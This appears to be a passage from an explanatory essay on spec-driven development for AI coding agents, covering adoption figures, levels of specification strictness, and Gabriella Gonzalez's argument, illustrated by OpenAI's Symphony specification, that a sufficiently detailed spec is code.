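The developer can correct each document before the next step begins. The documents also remain available to colleagues and to any agent that works on the program later, whereas a request typed into a chat is usually lost to them. GitHub, Amazon and others offer tools for this, and Agarwal and colleagues found specification files in more than 73,000 public projects. They estimate that 92% of the files date from 2026.

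*Spec-Driven Development* (2026), a practitioner's guide, distinguishes three levels of strictness. At the loosest, the specification guides only the initial development. At the middle level, developers keep the specification and the code consistent as the program changes. At the strictest, the specification replaces the code as the source of the program. The stricter levels need more upkeep than most specifications seem to get. In the 266 projects, 82% of the files had never changed after they were first saved, though some of these were records of a single change and didn't need updating.

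Makers of the tools generally want a specification to cover what the software should do and leave out how to build it, but about 78% of the specifications included both. Many developers added details of how to build the software, such as how the company's internal systems exchange data, because an agent had no way to infer them. Supplying such private requirements and domain knowledge is a good use of a specification.

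*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) lists 40 practices for finding gaps in a specification before an agent fills them. It reports that one team writes "must" instead of "should" because an agent may treat "should" as optional.

Most of the people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed thought specifications made their agents more reliable. But they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models over the same period, and one preferred to give the agent direct instructions. A team on Reddit wrote after months of use, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." The experiment with games, apps and websites is better evidence, because the same model built each program with and without a document. It covers small new programs, which suit the method. Developers likewise use specifications mostly for new features and skip them for minor repairs.

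Some developers said that drafting the specification with an agent helped them work out what they wanted. That benefit depends on the developer taking part, but the agent usually writes the draft, and most of the interviewees who used the tools read it only in part or had another model check it. If the agent writes into the draft an assumption that deleted customer records can't be recovered, the developer may still not know about it.

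### When the specification is as exact as code

The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez argues in the Haskell for all post *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) that generating programs from specifications saves much less work than its supporters think. A specification precise enough to produce a working program reliably has to be about as exact as the program, so somebody still has to do the programmer's work in English.

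Gonzalez's example is Symphony, an OpenAI program that manages coding agents. OpenAI published its specification and invited people to have an agent build the program from it in any language. The document lists the fields of a database one by one and includes passages that are more or less code. It even gives a formula for how long to wait before trying a failed task again:

delay = min(10,000 × 2^(attempt − 1), 300,000) milliseconds

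The program waits 10 seconds after the first failure, then 20, then 40, and never more than five minutes. Few people would call this description ordinary English.

Gonzalez had Claude Code build Symphony in Haskell, a less common programming language. The program had several bugs, and after Claude fixed them, the program still made no progress on a simple test task. More detail might have helped, but the specification was already a sixth as long as OpenAI's own code. Gonzalez suggests that adding more would probably produce something like the map in Jorge Luis Borges's story, which is as large as the empire it depicts.

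This was one attempt in March 2026, and agents have improved since. GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash, both cheap models, passed more than 70% of the Upwork jobs when given complete requirements in prose. Those requirements included exact names and error codes, so they were code-like in places, which partly supports Gonzalez.

The length of the Symphony document can also be used as evidence against the objection. If a sixth of the text had been enough, the agent would have supplied the rest, and most of the programmer's work would have disappeared. A specification has to be as exact as code only where the requester would reject the alternatives. Most people who ask for a program like Symphony wouldn't mind whether the second wait was 20 seconds or 25, so they could leave out the formula and let the agent choose. A company that pays a supplier for every attempt would need to specify the formula,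 but an agent that doesn't know about the supplier's charges has little reason to ask about it.
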